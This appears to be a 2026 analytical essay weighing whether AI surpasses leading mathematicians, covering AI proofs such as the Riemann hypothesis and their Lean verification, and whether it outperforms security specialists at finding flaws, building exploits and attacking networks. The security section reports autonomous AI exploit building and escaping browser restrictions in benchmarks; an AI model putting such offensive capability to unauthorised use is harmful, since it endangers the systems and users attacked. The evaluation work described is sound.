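In a blog post, *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson described the Unique Games and L = BPL proofs and noted that the Unique Games proof came with a Lean version. Alex Kontorovich, a mathematician quoted in Roberts's *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’*, thought that a person who had proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis would have won a Fields Medal at once.

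Most of these proofs needed far less steering and money than the Navier–Stokes proof. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* reports that nearly all came from one agent answering one prompt, and that the average result took computing equivalent to about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. The quasi-Riemann hypothesis was an exception to the standard procedure, and people edited its write-up for readability. *New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026) quotes one line of the prompt, which told the model to resolve the problem and present a full solution even if the problem was "open".

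OpenAI posed about 4,000 problems to the model. Dividing the 372 families by 4,000 gives about 9%, but this is only a rough guide to the model's success rate, because a family can cover more than one problem and OpenAI published only the results it considered significant. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) points out that OpenAI also did not reveal which problems the model failed to solve. An advisory group of mathematicians had urged AI companies to disclose their prompts, but IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI did not publish its own.

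The results also differ in how certain they are. At the time of release, 127 of the solved problems, about a third, had Lean proofs. OpenAI warned that manuscripts without a Lean proof might contain errors, and three of these have since been withdrawn. That is a small share of several hundred, but many of the papers run to more than 100 pages, and experts may take years to read them all.

### The Riemann hypothesis

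The Riemann hypothesis is that every zero of the zeta function has a real part of 1/2, apart from the "trivial" zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on. This limits the error in the estimated number of primes up to x to roughly x^(1/2). There are about 1.8 × 10^22 primes below 10^24. Ignoring slowly growing factors, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis limits the error in estimating that count to about 10^21, and the full hypothesis limits it to about 10^12, a billion times less.

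Anthropic had set Claude to work on the hypothesis earlier in the year. Claude failed to prove it but found a smaller result about the zeta function, Anthropic reported. The successful work took about six weeks. Alpöge's four-page note has a timeline running from October 6, with a result from OpenAI's release, to November 16, according to thezvi, which quotes the note.

The proof builds on an argument by Sergei Stepanov, who worked with function fields, where polynomials take the place of whole numbers. A polynomial of degree d has at most d zeros, counting a zero that occurs m times as m zeros. A polynomial of degree 1,000 can therefore have zeros at up to 1,000 points, but at no more than 100 if each zero occurs 10 times, so repeated zeros give a much stronger bound. Mathematicians detect repeated zeros by differentiating the polynomial, but whole numbers cannot be differentiated, and nobody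 knew how to make the argument work for ordinary primes.

Alpöge chose the direction. He was trying to combine two very different ideas that worked together in a simplified "toy" problem, and he guided Claude to a similar situation in the real problem. There they used theta lifts, which turn one highly symmetric function into another. Each lift imitates one repetition of a zero, so a long chain of lifts can act like a zero that occurs many times. Claude proposed using a chain of √X lifts for a sum over primes up to X. For primes up to a million, that is 1,000 lifts.

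Alpöge wrote that Claude made tens of contributions as striking as this one, and that it "far outpaced" him near the end. He also acknowledged that he had not mastered some of the mathematics, particularly higher-rank automorphic forms, the symmetric functions that the lifts operate on (IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026)). This division of labour rests on his own account, and he works for the company that sells Claude. But he also gives Claude much of the credit for the most famous proof of his career.

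menow.fr's *Claude face à Riemann* notes that the published documents include no procedure the public could follow to reproduce the process that led to the proof. The accounts of the proof also omit the computing cost and the number of failed attempts. It is therefore unknown whether Claude could have found the proof alone.

### What a Lean check guarantees

Alpöge released the 17.4 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files, without a conventional paper. No referee could read that much. The Lean and Mathlib communities nevertheless certified it the next day, November 21. (Mathlib is a shared library of mathematics written in Lean.) Their confidence rests on several separate checks:

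1. **The statement.** Mathlib already contained a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis, which Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had described well before the proof existed. The checkers used two comparison tools to confirm that Alpöge had proved this statement and had not substituted an easier one, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026).
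2. **The steps.** Lean's small core program, called the kernel, tests every step, so the proof's author does not have to be trustworthy, as Freer and Subramanian (2026), in *Lean*, explain.
3. **The assumptions.** A Lean file can declare a new axiom, or use the word "sorry" to skip a step. Either would let an author assume the very thing they were supposed to prove. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, confirmed that the five main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms.
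4. **The checker.** A kernel can have bugs, so programmers have written several independent ones. Two of them, nanoda and con-leche, accepted the whole proof in about 28 minutes and 3 minutes, according to HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026). The second of these comes with a formal proof that it cannot accept an incorrect proof.
5. **Tampering.** A Lean file can run code while a computer processes it, and malicious code might interfere with the check. The checkers therefore also tested an inert copy that contained only the proof, Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports.

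Sutherland also rebuilt the project on a computer with no network connection, and the resulting 61.5-billion-byte proof file matched the original exactly. Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, repeated the checks and found no errors. The proof could be wrong only if several independently written programs all missed the same mistake.

The weakest point of a Lean check is usually the formal statement, which may not match the intended theorem. The twin prime conjecture, for example, is that there are infinitely many primes p for which p + 2 is also prime. If someone wrote it in Lean as "for every n, there is a number p larger than n such that p or p + 2 is prime", Lean would accept a proof of a few lines, because this version follows from the ancient theorem that there are infinitely many primes. The "or" should be "and". A mistake in the definition of a more complicated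 object is much harder to spot.

That risk is very small for the Riemann hypothesis, because specialists wrote the statement for general use and many people have examined it since. Sutherland also used the proof to derive other statements known to be equivalent to the hypothesis, which would probably have exposed a faulty definition. The risk is larger for results whose formal statements are new and have had few readers.

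A Lean check also doesn't show how someone found a proof, whether its ideas are new or who deserves credit, and it doesn't make the proof understandable. Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, called the Riemann proof "exceedingly likely to be correct" but said no human understood it yet (ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann*).

### Understanding the proof, and a human rival

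Mathematicians have since made progress in understanding the argument. According to Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?*, Alpöge said his code was full of "garbage", and others soon cut it to 300,000 lines and then to 76,000, less than half a percent of the original. Rubinstein has published a draft guide to the methods, and some Fields medallists are beginning to follow the argument.

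The proof also covers part of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which extends the same claim to a wider family of functions. The verified version applies to Dirichlet L-functions, which help count primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15, but not to every function to which mathematicians have extended the conjecture.

As of November 22, the Clay Mathematics Institute still listed the Riemann hypothesis as unsolved because of its prize rules rather than doubts about the proof. Before it considers an award, the institute requires publication in a suitable outlet, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians (Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026)).

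A mathematician working without AI may also have been close. Hours after Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil, the president of the American Mathematical Society, announced that Alessandro Maria Masullo had written a separate draft proof. Masullo had shown it to other mathematicians months earlier. The 940-page manuscript takes a different approach, but Masullo says it is far from ready. It still has substantial gaps and has not passed a computer check. Many earlier attempts to prove the hypothesis have failed, and this one may too. If Masullo or others can fill the gaps, the hypothesis would have been within reach of an unaided person in the same year, which matters for any claim that AI has surpassed the best mathematicians.

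### The main results compared

| Date in 2026 | Result | System | Human role | Form of checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May | Disproof of Erdős's unit distance conjecture | Unreleased general-purpose OpenAI model | Chose a collection of problems for the model to try | Outside mathematicians read the proof |
| July | Counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture | Claude Fable 5 | Alpöge used the model to tackle the problem | Anyone can check a counterexample by calculation |
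| September | Breakdown of Navier–Stokes flows under a smooth force | About 10,000 agents running an unreleased OpenAI model | Chose the problem, divided up the agents and passed ideas between groups | Lean |
| October | 372 families of results, including the Unique Games Conjecture and L = BPL | The same OpenAI model, usually as a single agent | Usually one prompt per problem; the quasi-Riemann hypothesis was an exception | Lean for 127 problems at release; expert reading for the rest |
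| November | Riemann hypothesis, and its generalised form for Dirichlet L-functions | Claude | Alpöge set the direction and worked with Claude for about six weeks | Lean, several independent checkers and a comparison with Mathlib's statement |

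## Do the proofs show that AI surpasses the best mathematicians?

Each of AI's famous results in 2026 answered a question that a person had already asked. Proving a stated theorem is only one part of a mathematician's work. Mathematicians also choose which questions to pursue, invent definitions and theories, and explain results so that other people can use them.

Tao considers theory building at least as important as problem solving. Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* reports similar views from a mathematicians' congress in July. Even those who thought AI might eventually outdo people at every mathematical task said this would not mean mathematics was "solved", because only some of its goals involve open problems. An AI could therefore be better than the best mathematicians at one kind of work and worse at another.

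### Proving stated theorems

The case that AI now proves theorems better than anyone rests mainly on its proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Mathematicians had tried to prove the hypothesis for 167 years, so human neglect can't explain the result. The Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating said in Hindustan Times' *AI may have solved the most important problem in mathematics* (2026) that he had never expected to see even the quasi-Riemann hypothesis proved. He called the full proof "several orders of magnitude more shocking".

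The breadth of AI's results strengthens the case that it surpasses the best mathematicians. The model behind the October release proved major results in both number theory and theoretical computer science, while most leading mathematicians do work of that standard in one or two areas. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026), 25 Fields Medalists objected to how AI companies treat mathematics, but conceded that language models can solve major open problems in many of its fields.

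AI has also passed, or nearly passed, a test that a sceptic set in advance. In 2025 Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, compared AI in mathematics to chess programs before Deep Blue beat Kasparov. He said in Live Science's *AI is solving 'impossible' math problems* that the equivalent moment would come when a computer produced "a proof of a theorem that no human can prove". He added that mathematicians had not yet learned anything interesting from AI.

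The unit distance result ended that second complaint in May 2026. Buzzard's main test is harder to apply, because nobody can show that a theorem is beyond every human. The closest substitute is evidence that generations of mathematicians tried and failed to prove it, as they did with the Riemann hypothesis. But Alpöge guided Claude to its proof of the hypothesis, and Masullo's unfinished draft may yet show that a person could have proved it alone. The October proofs of the Unique Games Conjecture and L = BPL are better evidence of what AI can do unaided, because people steered the AI much less.

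In the same article, Tao predicted that AI would soon try tens of thousands of conjectures and solve many of them. He expected the most famous problems to remain unsolved, because dozens of mathematicians had already tried the standard techniques on them. The October release fits the first prediction, but the Riemann proof contradicts the second.

Aaronson (2026), in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, objected to raising the standard after each AI success. He described a "shell game" in which people accept AI's latest feat, insist that they never doubted it, and name a harder feat as the real test. He recalled that twenty years ago, even sceptical computer scientists would have agreed that the time to panic would be when AI solved a Millennium Prize problem. He suggested imagining how people then would have reacted to the news of September 2026. He no longer expects anyone to need him to prove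 a theorem.

This is a good reply to anyone who treated hard theorems as the decisive test until AI proved some, but it is weaker against standards that mathematicians held long before then. In his essay on the goals of mathematics, Tao cites William Thurston, another Fields medallist, who wrote in 1994 that the measure of mathematicians' success is whether they help people think more clearly about mathematics, not whether they meet a quota of theorems and proofs.

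One sceptical assessment of AI's ability to prove theorems soon became outdated. In August 2026 the security specialist Bruce Schneier and a co-author judged AI models "nowhere near as capable as experienced academic mathematicians" in Schneier on Security's *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics* (2026). They divided AI's results into counterexamples and new uses of known techniques. They argued that an expert in algebraic number theory who had set out to disprove the unit distance conjecture would probably have succeeded, but that nobody with that background had a reason to try.

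That explanation cannot account for the Riemann hypothesis, which number theorists had every reason to try to prove. The result was also a proof rather than a counterexample. Schneier and his co-author had listed Claude's earlier, failed attempt among the summer's achievements, and the successful one came three months later. Their low ranking of AI no longer holds for proving theorems, but their claim that AI had not built a substantial new theory has held up better.

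### Problems that AI failed to solve

First Proof, which tests AI on research problems that have been solved but not published, counted failures as well as successes. In its second round, four AI systems attempted ten problems without human help (Castelvecchi, 2026, *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test*).

The best system, from ETH Zurich, solved six of the ten problems. It used ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude together to check and improve ChatGPT's answers. All four systems failed on the same three problems. Johannes Schmitt, a member of the ETH team, said that the systems sometimes lacked one critical, unexpected idea, and sometimes had the right general approach but could not complete the details. Lauren Williams, one of the organisers, thought these three problems were further from the published literature than the rest, in either their subject or the ideas they needed,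 but she was not sure that they were harder.

The headline that humans outperformed AI can mislead, because the human score was ten out of ten by design. Each contributor supplied a problem they had already solved in their own speciality, with no time limit. Nobody tested whether any one mathematician could solve six of the ten, though it seems unlikely that one could. The organisers also admitted only publicly available models, so the round gives little evidence about the unreleased models of the time and none about the later models behind the autumn's proofs.

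AI has also failed on many problems more recently. Of the 68 conjectures in FrontierMath Erdős, 51 were still open on October 29. AI is far from solving every problem mathematicians pose, but people haven't solved these conjectures either.

Daniel Litt argued on an Epoch AI podcast in January that AI's mathematical abilities could stay uneven for a long time. Grant Sanderson, who makes the 3Blue1Brown mathematics videos, gave the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel an older example. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, AI solved the geometry problem in 19 seconds. It missed a gold medal because two of the six problems were in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangements, where it struggled.

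The autumn's results made AI's performance more even across branches of mathematics, but First Proof suggests that it differs between problems close to the existing literature and problems far from it. Ten months is also too short to test a forecast about "a long time".

AI appears to play a more modest role in everyday research than in the famous proofs. Epoch AI found that 25% of new mathematics preprints acknowledged AI use in August, up from 4% in April. Only 6% credited AI with a substantial research contribution. These figures depend on what authors chose to disclose, and they predate the October release.

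### Making definitions and theories

Before AI had proved the Riemann hypothesis, Sanderson described two forms a proof might take. One would connect existing fields. In his example, the number theorist Hugh Montgomery mentioned his formula for the spacing of the zeta function's zeros in a chance conversation with the physicist Freeman Dyson, who recognised it from the study of energy levels in atomic nuclei. A language model that knows both subjects should be able to notice such a link without that conversation.

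The other form would require "building a new mountain", meaning a new body of theory. Sanderson's example was Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. The proof links elliptic curves to objects called modular forms. Mathematicians had to develop the theories of both before anyone could ask about the link. Sanderson thought coming up with the right new ideas in this way was a different skill from those AI had shown.

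By that standard, the Riemann proof looks more like a connection between known ideas than a new theory. Stepanov's argument and theta lifts already existed, and Claude's chain of lifts combined them in a striking new way. The chain may grow into a theory of its own, but specialists are still working through the proof.

They may not know for decades. In Patel's *Terence Tao*, an interview from March, Tao described how astronomers worked out the planets' motions. Copernicus put the Sun at the centre of the solar system but kept circular orbits, and Patel notes that his model made worse predictions than Ptolemy's Earth-centred one. Anyone judging the two models on accuracy alone would have rejected the better idea. Kepler later replaced the circles with ellipses, using observations by Tycho Brahe that were ten times more precise than any before, and Newton explained Kepler's laws about a century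 after that.

Mathematical definitions present the same difficulty. Lean can confirm that a theorem follows from a definition, but not that the definition is useful. Mathematicians took decades to recognize the value of many of the best human theories, so the lack of a celebrated AI theory by December 2026 is only weak evidence that AI can't create one.

The search for unusual elliptic curves provides more direct evidence. An elliptic curve has an equation of the form y² = x³ + ax + b. A rational point on the curve is a solution where x and y are both fractions. A straight line through two rational points usually meets the curve at a third, so a few starting points can generate infinitely many others. The curve's rank is the number of independent starting points needed to generate its infinite families. The rational points form a group T ⊕ ℤʳ, where T is finite and r is the rank.

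Most curves have rank 0 or 1, and high ranks are very rare. One standard catalogue has hundreds of thousands of curves of rank 2 but only 19 of rank 5. Nobody knows whether ranks have an upper limit. High-rank curves are hard to find, but a computer can check one easily, because 30 independent points on a curve prove that its rank is at least 30.

The record rank rose from 28 to 29 in 2024, after 18 years without change. In August 2026 Alpöge and Ava Howell, a systems engineer, used Claude to find curves of rank at least 30 and then 31. Spektrum's *Zahlentheorie* reports that they did so within days, using a fairly simple prompt that asked for a curve and the x-coordinates of 30 independent points on it. On the social network Mathstodon, theHigherGeometer (2026) noted that the mathematicians Noam Elkies and Zev Klagsbrun, with the amateur number theorist Samuel Li, had reached 32 by October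 17.

Finding a curve of rank 30 was one of the challenges in FrontierMath: Open Problems. Epoch AI's *Elliptic Curves over ℚ of Large Rank* now marks it as solved by AI. Epoch AI had hoped that any AI solution would involve "a useful new idea", but the record curves all come from a technique that Elkies pioneered in 2006. He found a geometric surface that yields high-rank curves when sliced in the right way.

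AI has helped people use that technique on an enormous scale. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* cites Li's estimate that he and others had searched about 10¹⁹ curves by November. They had found three of rank at least 32. Li has also found several more surfaces that work, so the method itself has advanced a little. But Lewis Combes, who helped find one of the three curves, had half expected a new record every week, which would have suggested that someone had a method for reaching ever higher ranks. The record stayed at 32, and he saw no hint that any person or computer had such a method.

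For ranks, AI got far more results from an existing human idea, but neither AI nor mathematicians have found the new idea that would settle whether ranks have a limit.

### Choosing questions

A good question can be valuable long before anyone answers it. Mathematicians developed much of number theory by proving results that assume the Riemann hypothesis, which they have not been able to prove. Tao told Patel that finding a fruitful problem and thinking of possible answers are separate steps in science, and he doubted that thinking of answers was still what held science back.

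AI has helped people form questions for several years. Marc Lackenby, a mathematician at Oxford, worked with Google DeepMind on conjectures linking two areas of topology, the study of properties that survive stretching and bending. Their first conjecture was wrong because it left out a quantity. Lackenby told Live Science that the AI had already detected this quantity, but that the team had dismissed it as noise. People still chose the two areas and had to work out the connection themselves, because the AI couldn't describe it.

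AI systems also choose directions within a problem. Most mathematicians who worked on Erdős's unit distance conjecture had tried to prove it, but OpenAI's model disproved it. Schneier and his co-author accept that choosing the right direction is a form of creativity. But this choice is much narrower than deciding what a field should study. For the Riemann hypothesis, Alpöge provided even the direction.

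Rodrigo Ochigame, a historian of computing at Leiden University, expects people to spend more time setting research directions and judging which ideas are deep, according to The Washington Post's *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor* (2026). This forecast doesn't establish that people do this work better than AI. A direct test would have experts rate questions from AI systems and leading mathematicians without knowing the source, then follow the questions for years to see which proved fruitful.

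### Explaining results

The Fields medallists' letter appeared on September 11, three days after the Navier–Stokes announcement, and had over 7,000 signatures within a week. The medallists called solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. In the past, whoever solved a famous problem almost always introduced new methods, which other mathematicians then discussed and simplified until students could learn them from a textbook. AI can now produce a solution before any of this happens. One signatory, Hugo Duminil-Copin, compared this to being airdropped on the summit of Everest instead of climbing it (Hindustan Times' *Top mathematicians are outraged by OpenAI’s methods*).

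Timothy Gowers, also a Fields medallist, agreed with much of the letter but didn't sign it. In *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, Gowers (2026) described a spectrum of mathematicians, from those who seek understanding in order to solve problems to those who solve problems in order to understand. He didn't want to imply that either attitude was wrong.

He did share the view that people learn from problems they fail to solve. As a boy he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem and began listing the differences between successive cubes. The cubes 1, 8, 27, 64 and 125 differ by 7, 19, 37 and 61. Those numbers differ by 12, 18 and 24, which differ by 6. He discovered that taking differences of successive nth powers n times always gives a constant, n × (n − 1) × … × 1. The pattern did not lead him to a proof, but it helped him understand polynomials when he later studied them.

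Timothy Nguyen, a researcher at Google DeepMind, replied to the medallists that standards of understanding change. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), he pointed to the classification of finite simple groups, a human proof spread over thousands of pages that no individual can fully absorb. Mathematicians may need to interpret some AI proofs collectively too. This is a fair answer to the idea that a proof is worthless until one person understands it all, but people would still have to do the interpreting.

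The letter concerns what AI companies do to mathematics, so the proofs themselves are better evidence of whether AI explains worse than people. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper is 166 pages long but has little of the explanation that mathematicians usually provide. Tao finds AI's grammar nearly flawless, but says its proofs often include long passages on trivial steps and only brief ones on the new steps. In a human proof, readers can often find the difficult part by noticing where the writing is unusually careful, and too much polish can remove that signal.

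First Proof found similar faults. Several systems solved one problem by adapting an earlier paper, and in places copied its phrases line by line without citing it. The referees graded the writing as well as the mathematics, and still passed answers to most of the problems. AI can therefore write proofs that experts find acceptable, but they are still well short of the best human exposition. Tao expects considerable improvement.

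People may also have too little reason to explain AI results themselves. The mathematician David Bessis asked in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) who would have an incentive to make sense of a famous result after an AI user had announced it and received the attention.

### A verdict for each kind of work

AI is now superhuman at proving stated theorems, if measured by the number of major open problems solved across many fields. No mathematician has a comparable record over a few months, and most of the October proofs needed only one prompt and a modest amount of computing. It is less certain that AI surpasses a leading specialist on a single problem in the specialist's own area. Nobody has tested the newest models and the best specialists on the same problems with equal time, and a mathematician guided the AI on the most famous proof.

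No evidence shows that AI chooses questions better than the best mathematicians do. It can suggest conjectures and pick promising approaches, but people chose the problems behind all the major results of 2026.

AI has not yet matched the best mathematicians' record of making definitions and theories. The Riemann proof may change that if its methods turn out to be useful elsewhere.

AI is still worse than the best people at explaining results. This conclusion is the most likely to change soon, because experts can judge an explanation in days or weeks, while the value of a question or a theory can take decades to become clear.

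## Does AI outperform the best human security specialists?

Computer security, like mathematics, involves several kinds of work, and AI is better at some than at others. Specialists find flaws by reading a program's code or feeding it unusual inputs. They build exploits to show what an attacker could do with a flaw. They attack a whole network by combining many small weaknesses until they control the computers they are targeting. They repair a flaw by changing the program to remove the weakness without breaking anything else.

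AI now finds security flaws about as well as elite researchers do, and it finds far more of them. It often builds exploits for these flaws without help. The newest models have also taken over a well-secured test network, though no human defenders tried to stop them. AI is weakest at fixing flaws, and its fixes still need human review. Few of the tests meet the standards for a fair comparison with humans, so the evidence is clearer about how fast AI is improving than about how it ranks against the best specialists.

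### Finding flaws

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find software vulnerabilities on its own. Anthropic considered the model so dangerous that it set up Project Glasswing, which let companies such as Microsoft, Google and Apple use it to fix their software before the model's public release.

The number of published flaws then rose sharply. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports that the monthly total of high- and critical-severity flaws at 21 notable organisations was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. For June, Epoch AI counted around 1,500 such flaws, more than 3.5 times the highest monthly total before Mythos. Project Glasswing claims to have found over 10,000 in all, many of them not yet public.

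These totals depend on how much people spend on searching as well as on the model's skill. Suppose a company spends $100,000 on AI searches and finds 20 serious flaws, then spends $500,000 with the same model and finds another 60. The second search found three times as many flaws without any improvement in the model. Each flaw also cost more on average, $8,333 instead of $5,000, because the first search had already found the easy ones.

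Spending surged in 2026. Project Glasswing included up to $100 million in credits for Anthropic's models, and OpenAI started a similar programme called Daybreak. To separate a model's skill from the effect of higher spending, someone would have to give an older and a newer model the same code and the same budget. In June, Epoch AI knew of no public benchmark hard enough to test the best models' ability to find flaws in source code.

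There are signs that earlier models were already good at finding security flaws. AISLE, a security start-up, reported that some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic used to showcase Mythos Preview. Recognising a flaw that someone has already located may be much easier than finding it among millions of lines of code, so this is only weak evidence that the small models could have found these flaws on their own.

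Some companies in Project Glasswing compared the model with people. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, considered Mythos Preview as good as elite security researchers, although the model found no entirely new classes of vulnerability. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, estimated that in under three weeks the leading models had done a year's worth of penetration testing, which means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. These are judgements rather than scored test results, but both companies have the experience to recognise good human work.

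The result on curl, a widely used library for transferring data, was much more modest. Mythos Preview found one low-severity vulnerability and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it found more advanced problems than earlier tools had. But curl is among the most heavily audited software, and its maintainers had reportedly already checked it with several AI scanners. Nobody knows how many flaws were left, so the model may have missed some or there may have been almost nothing to find.

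Later audits with AI did find two critical flaws in another very exposed program, PHP, a programming language that an estimated 70% of websites use. Security researchers reported the flaws after audits using OpenAI and Google models, and PHP's developers released emergency fixes on October 21, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (October 2026). Attackers and defenders both had strong reasons to examine PHP, so a lack of interest can't explain why others had missed the flaws. However, the researchers chose the target and ran the audits, and two successes don't show how often such audits succeed.

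AI's clearest advantage over people at finding flaws is the number it can find. Showing that it finds the hardest flaws better than the best researchers would require testing both on unfamiliar code, with equal time. Epoch AI judged Mythos Preview perhaps comparable to an elite researcher, and thought it improved on earlier models mainly by raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws matter. Both improvements come partly from its skill at building exploits, because a working exploit proves that a suspected flaw is real.

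### Building exploits

Epoch AI's cyber index is a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index that combines about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test exploit building. The general method behind these indices assumes that a model's score on a benchmark follows an S-shaped curve:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. The formula has the same shape as the Elo formula for chess, with a benchmark in place of the opponent. The values are chosen to best fit all the known scores, so models can share a scale even if their scores come from different benchmarks.

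The curve also explains why people disagreed about Mythos Preview. If a is 1 and two models are 4 and 5 units above a benchmark's difficulty, they score 98% and 99%, which looks like a tie. On a benchmark 4 units harder, they score 50% and 73%. Many of the tests that people first used to compare Mythos Preview with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 were close to saturated. Some testers had also used an earlier, weaker version of Mythos Preview.

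When the index included two harder benchmarks, ExploitBench and ExploitGym, Mythos Preview scored about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months). At the earlier pace, AI would have reached its level around November instead of April. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months. ExploitBench has 41 real flaws in the part of a browser that runs web programs, and ExploitGym has 898 in browsers, operating systems and other software. Both give the model a description of each flaw, so they test exploit building separately from finding flaws.

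The index compares models only with one another. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, roughly compares them with people by estimating how long each task would take an expert. A model's "time horizon" is the length of task, measured in expert time, that it can complete at a given success rate. In AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 has a horizon of 16 minutes at an 80% success rate. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the best models' horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, or nearly sixfold per year.

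Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend and solved nearly all the tasks in the test. The suite has six tasks that AISI estimates would take an expert more than eight hours. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. GPT-5.5 did the same on five, and solved the sixth every time without the limit. But AISI timed experts on just over a third of the suite and has few human times for the longest tasks. A different expert might also be much faster. The results show that AI can reliably do work that would take a specialist a full day, but not that it beats the best specialist.

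By July, testers had doubts about the older benchmarks. David Slater, a co-founder of the security company Armadin, said in Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* that his company had found the public benchmarks "totally saturated" by late 2025. He thought the field was still far from measuring whether a model could do something dangerous in a real environment.

FrontierCyber, a benchmark from the AI security lab Irregular, comes closer to that. It uses real phones, databases, online services and networks with their normal defences, and nobody plants a flaw or hints at where to look. Help Net Security's *Scoring AI hackers when there is no answer key* (2026) describes how Irregular detects partial success. For example, Irregular installs an app with a unique name on a phone. A web browser should not be able to detect which apps are on the phone, so if the name appears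 in the model's reasoning, the model has probably got past the browser's restrictions.

Irregular estimates each challenge's difficulty before any model tries it. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares the model with its predecessor:

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |
| All 226 challenges | 34 solved (15%) | 86 solved (38%) |

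Both models did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones, so the predictions are only a rough guide to what is difficult for AI. GPT-6 Astra also found several previously unknown flaws, including one in a widely used database system that let it run its own code on the server. Another exploit worked in a common browser, but only because a layer of protection was switched off for the test. An attacker would have needed a second flaw to use it against ordinary users.

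For exploits, AI is clearly at expert level and improving quickly, but GPT-6 Astra did not succeed against any fully hardened target. The benchmark has no human score, so it is unclear how many of the 140 unsolved challenges a leading team could solve. Some may have no solution, because nobody deliberately built one in.

### Contests between people and AI

Hacking contests offer more direct comparisons. In the most common kind, called capture the flag, organisers hide a piece of text in each target, and contestants submit it to prove they broke in. In March 2025 Claude solved 19 of 20 challenges in a contest between AI and human teams. Anthropic reported that Claude solved none three weeks later at PlaidCTF, a much harder event.

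The largest comparison was NeuroGrid, a 72-hour contest in November 2025. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* (2026) gives results for 958 human-only teams and 120 teams using AI agents. All the teams faced the same 36 challenges. People supervised the AI agents, so the contest compared people using AI with people working without it.

The AI teams solved challenges at 3.2 times the rate of the human teams, largely because more than half of the human teams finished no challenge. Among the top 5% of teams, the ratio was 1.69, though this is a rough figure because the top 5% of the 120 AI teams is only six teams.

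In a three-day contest, the best human team completed all 36 challenges and the best AI team completed 32, according to Help Net Security's *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team*. People did better on the hardest problems, including three that no AI team solved. However, the best AI teams worked three to four times faster than the best human teams, so a much shorter contest might have favoured AI.

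NeuroGrid took place before Mythos Preview, and by 2026 strong teams that did not use AI were hard to find. At a large Hack The Box contest that year, 17 of the top 25 teams had AI agents. Fifteen teams completed every challenge, up from three in 2025 and two in 2024. Hack The Box did not attribute the whole increase to AI, because the challenges and contestants had also changed. The strongest teams may also simply have been the first to adopt AI.

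Scores in some contests no longer separate the best entrants. At BSidesSF 2026, an AI system from Veria Labs solved all 52 challenges and finished first of 688 teams on a tiebreak. Sixteen teams had the same maximum score, according to Shapira (2026) in *From mayhem to multi-agent hackers*.

Contests on live systems have no fixed maximum score. In summer 2026 the security company Tenzai won the three-month HackerOne contest, in which entrants look for flaws in the networks of banks, airlines, government agencies and other organisations. Metz reports in *A hacking competition shows the power of China's approach to AI* that Tenzai used open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, from the Chinese company Z.ai. According to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*, AISI found that such models trail the best closed ones by four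 to seven months in cyber ability. Tenzai's own software and staff therefore probably contributed a lot, and the win is evidence of what a team of people and AI can do, rather than a model alone.

### Attacking a whole network

*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) tested AI agents and ten security professionals on a university's live computer science network of about 8,000 machines. The professionals received $2,000 each and agreed to work for at least 10 hours. The AI agents had the same kind of computer and the same student-level account as the professionals. The main agent, ARTEMIS, had a supervisor that assigned tasks to other AI agents and a separate component that checked their findings. The researchers scored ARTEMIS's first 10 hours of work.

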